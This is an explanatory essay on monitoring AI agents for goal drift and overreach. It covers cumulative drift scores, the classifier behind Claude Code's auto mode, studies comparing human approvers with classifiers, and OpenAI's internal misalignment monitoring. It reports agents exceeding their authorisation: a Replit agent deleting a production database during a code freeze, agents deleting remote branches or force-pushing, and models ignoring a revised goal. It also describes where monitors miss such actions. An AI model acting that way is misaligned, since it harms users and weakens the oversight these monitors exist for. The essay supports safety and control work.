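*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, by Siu and colleagues, compares each action with the original objective o₀. Their other paper, *Position*, compares it with whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing, and uses a separate check of whether anyone authorised that objective. Under the second definition, a robot that has switched to clearing the table passes the action check each time it clears a plate. Siu and colleagues accept this and say that the checks work only in combination.

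Even a fixed reference has to be updated when the person changes their mind. Menon and colleagues tested such a change by rewriting the prompt after 15 steps, switching the goal from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor that used either recent behaviour or the old prompt as its reference would have passed these models and flagged the ones that correctly switched.

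Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that only someone with authority over the goal should be able to revise it. They add that the reference for judging drift may have to come from outside the agent's record. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. The ambiguous cup demonstrations can create such a pair, because the record doesn't show which goal the person meant.

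Factories face a similar choice when they monitor production. Charts that use only the latest measurement are very good at catching large changes quickly, according to JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*. Cumulative charts add up deviations from a target and are better for small shifts. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 result that a cumulative chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation does so about four times as fast.

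An agent monitor could use the same idea. If a judge gives each action a score cₜ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the task, the monitor could compute

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.5 − cₜ)

and raise an alarm when S exceeds 2. A coding agent that renames one function after another, with each renaming scoring 0.1, would set off the alarm on the sixth. Task Shield would pass all six. The cumulative rule has its own weakness, since a long but necessary search through unfamiliar code might also score low.

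### Stopping an action in time

A single action can cause harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze. Checking the command before it ran could have prevented the deletion, whereas judging the finished run would have been too late. However, if every action is checked, even a low false-alarm rate per action interrupts most long runs.

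A monitor can consider the whole run so far without waiting for the run to end. The system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) adds the agent's proposed action to a graph of the run and checks the graph for signs of drift before the action takes effect. If it finds none, the action goes ahead.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to give earlier warning. In their main example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It uses earlier runs of the same category of task to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps. The table shows the results on 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

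| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Same judge, with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The category of task explains most of the comparison's result, which makes it weaker evidence for tracking the whole run than it appears. In the full dataset, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97% of violations with 12% false alarms.

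The labels also favour SafetyDrift, because they come largely from the same rules as its risk levels. Those rules don't check an email's content, so they may count a properly cleaned summary as a leak. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a task that depends more on content. It contains 1,000 sequences of actions whose early steps look acceptable in isolation, and a model has to predict from those steps whether the sequence will end in an unethical act.

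Shen and colleagues trained a supervisor that intervenes during the run. A quick yes-or-no judgment determines whether the supervisor reasons at length and redirects the agent. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 interventions per task. The same model without training raised it by only 1.84 points.

This shows that timely intervention can help, but most of the drift was wasted effort, such as searching for a film again after finding the actress's name. The quick judgment also learned to predict how much an intervention would change the outcome, for better or worse. That helps in deciding when to step in, but it doesn't establish that the agent has departed from what the person wanted.

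*The Ineliminable Anchor* offers a way to decide how often to check. If each step is correct with probability at least p, provided all the earlier ones were, then L steps are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permissible gap between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, checks can be 13 steps apart. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts the gap to two steps, which is close to checking every action. The formula treats all errors alike, so Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the run.

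## Whether people catch what they are shown

Asking the person who gave the instruction helps only if they notice the problem. They may miss it because they are busy or have already approved fifty similar requests that day. An owner who receives a photograph of the blue cup on the shelf may tap "yes" without noticing that it is the wrong colour, and so approve the error.

If a monitor flags a share d of errors and a person recognises a share r of the flagged ones, together they correct a share d × r of all errors. When the monitor flags 90% of errors, 45% of all errors are corrected if the person recognises half of the flagged ones, and 9% if the person recognises one in ten. Developers disagree about how large r is, and about whether a second model should make the decision instead of the person.

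### Alarm fatigue and automation complacency

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms after many needless ones. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They noticed fewer of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed them well when monitoring the engines was their only task.

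Someone who supervises a coding agent faces both problems, since most of the agent's requests are harmless and the supervisor usually has other work to do. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. By August, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

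A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 999 in 1,000 actions are fine, a perfectly careful user still approves 99.9% of all actions. To measure attention, someone has to plant a bad action and see who stops it.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, which is itself a language model. By November 2026 it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It handles each proposed action as follows:

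1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then answers yes or no to blocking the action. Its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons at length before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to step in.

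The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but incomplete account of an action can't influence it. It doesn't receive tool outputs either.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server.

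| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Overeager actions are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt one in a real session. The sample has only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The user could have quickly corrected this error if asked.

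### How many alarms are real

An alarm's credibility depends on how common bad actions are as well as on the classifier's error rates. If π is the share of actions that are overeager, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(overeager | alarm) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is overeager. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are overeager, and the classifier flags 83 of them and misses 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 acceptable actions, which adds about 400 false alarms. Only 83 of the 483 alarms, or 17%, are real. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.)

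Someone who dismissed all of these alarms unread would be right 83% of the time, so people can learn to ignore even a fairly accurate monitor. The 83% figure assumes a rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, 68% of alarms would be real, and at 1 in 10,000 only 2% would be. If alarms depended on the quick answer alone, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 93 real alarms and about 8,500 false ones.

Auto mode avoids much of this problem because the agent receives the alarm first, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and 20 in one session would take 5,000 acceptable actions on average. In practice they probably cluster, since an agent tends to retry with a similar command. Even so, a user who gets a request has more reason to take it seriously than one would expect from the 17% figure.

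Under the same arrangement, the user may not pay attention to most real alarms. If the agent misread the request, it can respond to a block by finding a safer way to do the wrong thing.

### People compared with the classifier

For the August report, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran the command, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

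Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures are consistent with the totals and fix the remaining two:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, about 5%. Requiring their approval for every command the classifier allowed would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have brought back all the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

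The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The study design also probably made people perform worse than they would in their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. But to match the classifier, more careful testers would have had to stop over six times as many commands.

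Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

### When the request is ambiguous

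Departures from intent are often less clearly dangerous than the planted commands were. Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its announcement of the feature, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently on 128 ambiguous permission cases from software operations. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

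That November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The table shows how often each agent's own checker made the wrong decision.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
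| Codex, from OpenAI | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's decisions also varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the same 24 actions, with 10 approved in one run and 16 in another.

These rates are much worse than Anthropic's mainly because the tasks leave out information on purpose. In one task, the user asks to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs, so no checker had access to those rules, though a cautious one could have requested clarification.

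When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer authorised actions. The agents improved even more, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the statement. However, the statements came from the answer key, so they were complete, which a user's own description may not be.

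Neither of these tests included people. A user who asked for the deletion has an advantage over any checker because they know whose files they meant. That knowledge helps only if the approval request shows who owns the files and the user reads the request.

### When people do better

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on automated review. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

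The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of its overreaching actions, letting through 148 of 245. Yan reports that this was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than automated review, which implies that those two blocked roughly 60% and 54%. The group that judged every action therefore did at least as well as automated review here, and over four times as well as Anthropic's testers.

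The difference in base rates may explain much of this. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were bad, and there were only 18 requests in the simulated day, so participants had good reason to stay alert and little time to tire. The requests also described each action, whereas a developer often has to work out what a shell command will do. Anthropic's conditions are closer to a working day with a coding agent, where one bad request may follow dozens of harmless ones.

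The standing rules did badly mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the overreaching actions back to them during the day. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The rules reduced requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but fewer interruptions didn't by themselves produce better decisions.

Explicit limits help a checker a great deal, as Yang and colleagues show, but people may be reluctant to commit to them before seeing a particular case.

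### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

A company can also send alarms to trained reviewers instead of the person who gave the instruction. OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

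Very few runs produced alerts that needed human review. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is about seven cases a day, few enough for specialists to read properly. If the monitor had escalated 0.4% of 20 million runs, reviewers would have received more than 500 cases a day.

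The small number doesn't measure how many bad runs the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were 30 such reports and they were a random sample of bad runs, catching all of them would put the miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. But employees only report the departures they notice, and the monitor may miss the same ones they do.

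By October the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews runs, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. Such stages can filter out many false alarms before they reach reviewers, but they can also miss real cases. If each of four stages examines only what the previous one passed on, and passes on 90% of the real cases it receives, people receive about 66% of all real cases. A miss rate for the whole sequence is therefore more useful than one for any single stage.

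### What to show, and in what order

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. One explanation is that people read plans more carefully. A plan also describes the work in terms of what the person wants done. A robot's owner can judge "put the blue cup on the shelf" at a glance, but not a sequence of joint angles, and a request to close the gripper looks the same whether the robot is reaching for the blue cup or a different one.

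The figures don't show that people are 13 times better at finding errors in plans than in actions. A developer may reject a sensible plan because they have thought of something to add, and nobody counted how many of the plans or actions were wrong. A fair test would plant the same error in both, such as a plan with a step that deletes another user's files and a request to run the command that deletes them.

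Approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from doing something else afterward. In the cleared-table case, the owner might approve a plan to shelve the red cup, and the robot might follow it exactly and then start on the plates. An approved plan would still help because it is more precise than the original instruction. A monitor could compare each later action with the plan and ask the owner again when the agent departs from it.

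An alarm also needs enough detail for the person to judge it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, advises that the person responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with the intended work and check any changes already made. But the alert gives only a category of concern, or no reason at all, so developers have to find the relevant actions in their own records. A message such as "you asked for files from your own project; this command deletes 14 files that belong to Maria" would let the person decide much faster.

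When several alarms need attention, it makes sense to rank them by probability times harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one alarm signals a deletion that would cost $100,000, and a 60% chance that another signals an unwanted renaming that would cost $50 to undo. The expected losses are $5,000 and $30, so the possible deletion should come first even though it is less likely.

The severity of an action is a poor guide to whether the person intended it, though. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with explicit limits, Yang and colleagues looked at out-of-scope actions that the checker rated as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A blue cup on the shelf would rank near the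 bottom of any list ordered by harm, even though the robot clearly did the wrong thing. A system can keep such cases out of the urgent queue and still show them to the person at the end of the run.

### Pausing while the person decides

Whether a correct alarm comes in time depends on the detection delay, the person's response time and how soon the harm occurs. If nothing stops the agent in the meantime, the person can prevent the harm only if

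detection delay + response time < time from onset to harm

Suppose a robot takes four seconds to turn towards the blue cup, pick it up and put it on a shelf. If a monitor reacts after one second, the owner has three seconds to look up, understand the problem and take control. An owner who needs five seconds will be too late. Some of the robot monitors described earlier may not react before the robot has finished. OGAM can't stop a robot in the first five seconds, and Reward-DAgger may take about 11 seconds to respond to a stall.

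If the robot stops as soon as the alarm sounds, the owner's response time no longer matters. The owner can look at the cup properly, and a false alarm only causes a delay. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while pouring coffee may overfill the cup, and a car can't just stop in the middle of a motorway. In those cases the robot needs a safe way to hold or retreat, such as Rewind-IL's return to an earlier position, before it asks for help.

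A review within 30 minutes is too late to stop a software agent from deleting a database, but it can limit further damage and help people restore what they lost. OpenAI warns developers that its monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor raises an alarm, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. According to IT Brief Australia, faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check its internal agents' actions before they take effect.

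Pausing a software agent is usually easier than pausing a robot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

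A pause is more disruptive when the person is away. An agent that stops at midnight over a harmless command may lose a night of working time, and its owner may respond by turning the monitor off. One compromise is to hold only the suspicious action and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it, as long as that work is easy to undo. If the alarm is a sign that the agent has misunderstood the whole task, the other work may be wasted too, so the agent should wait.
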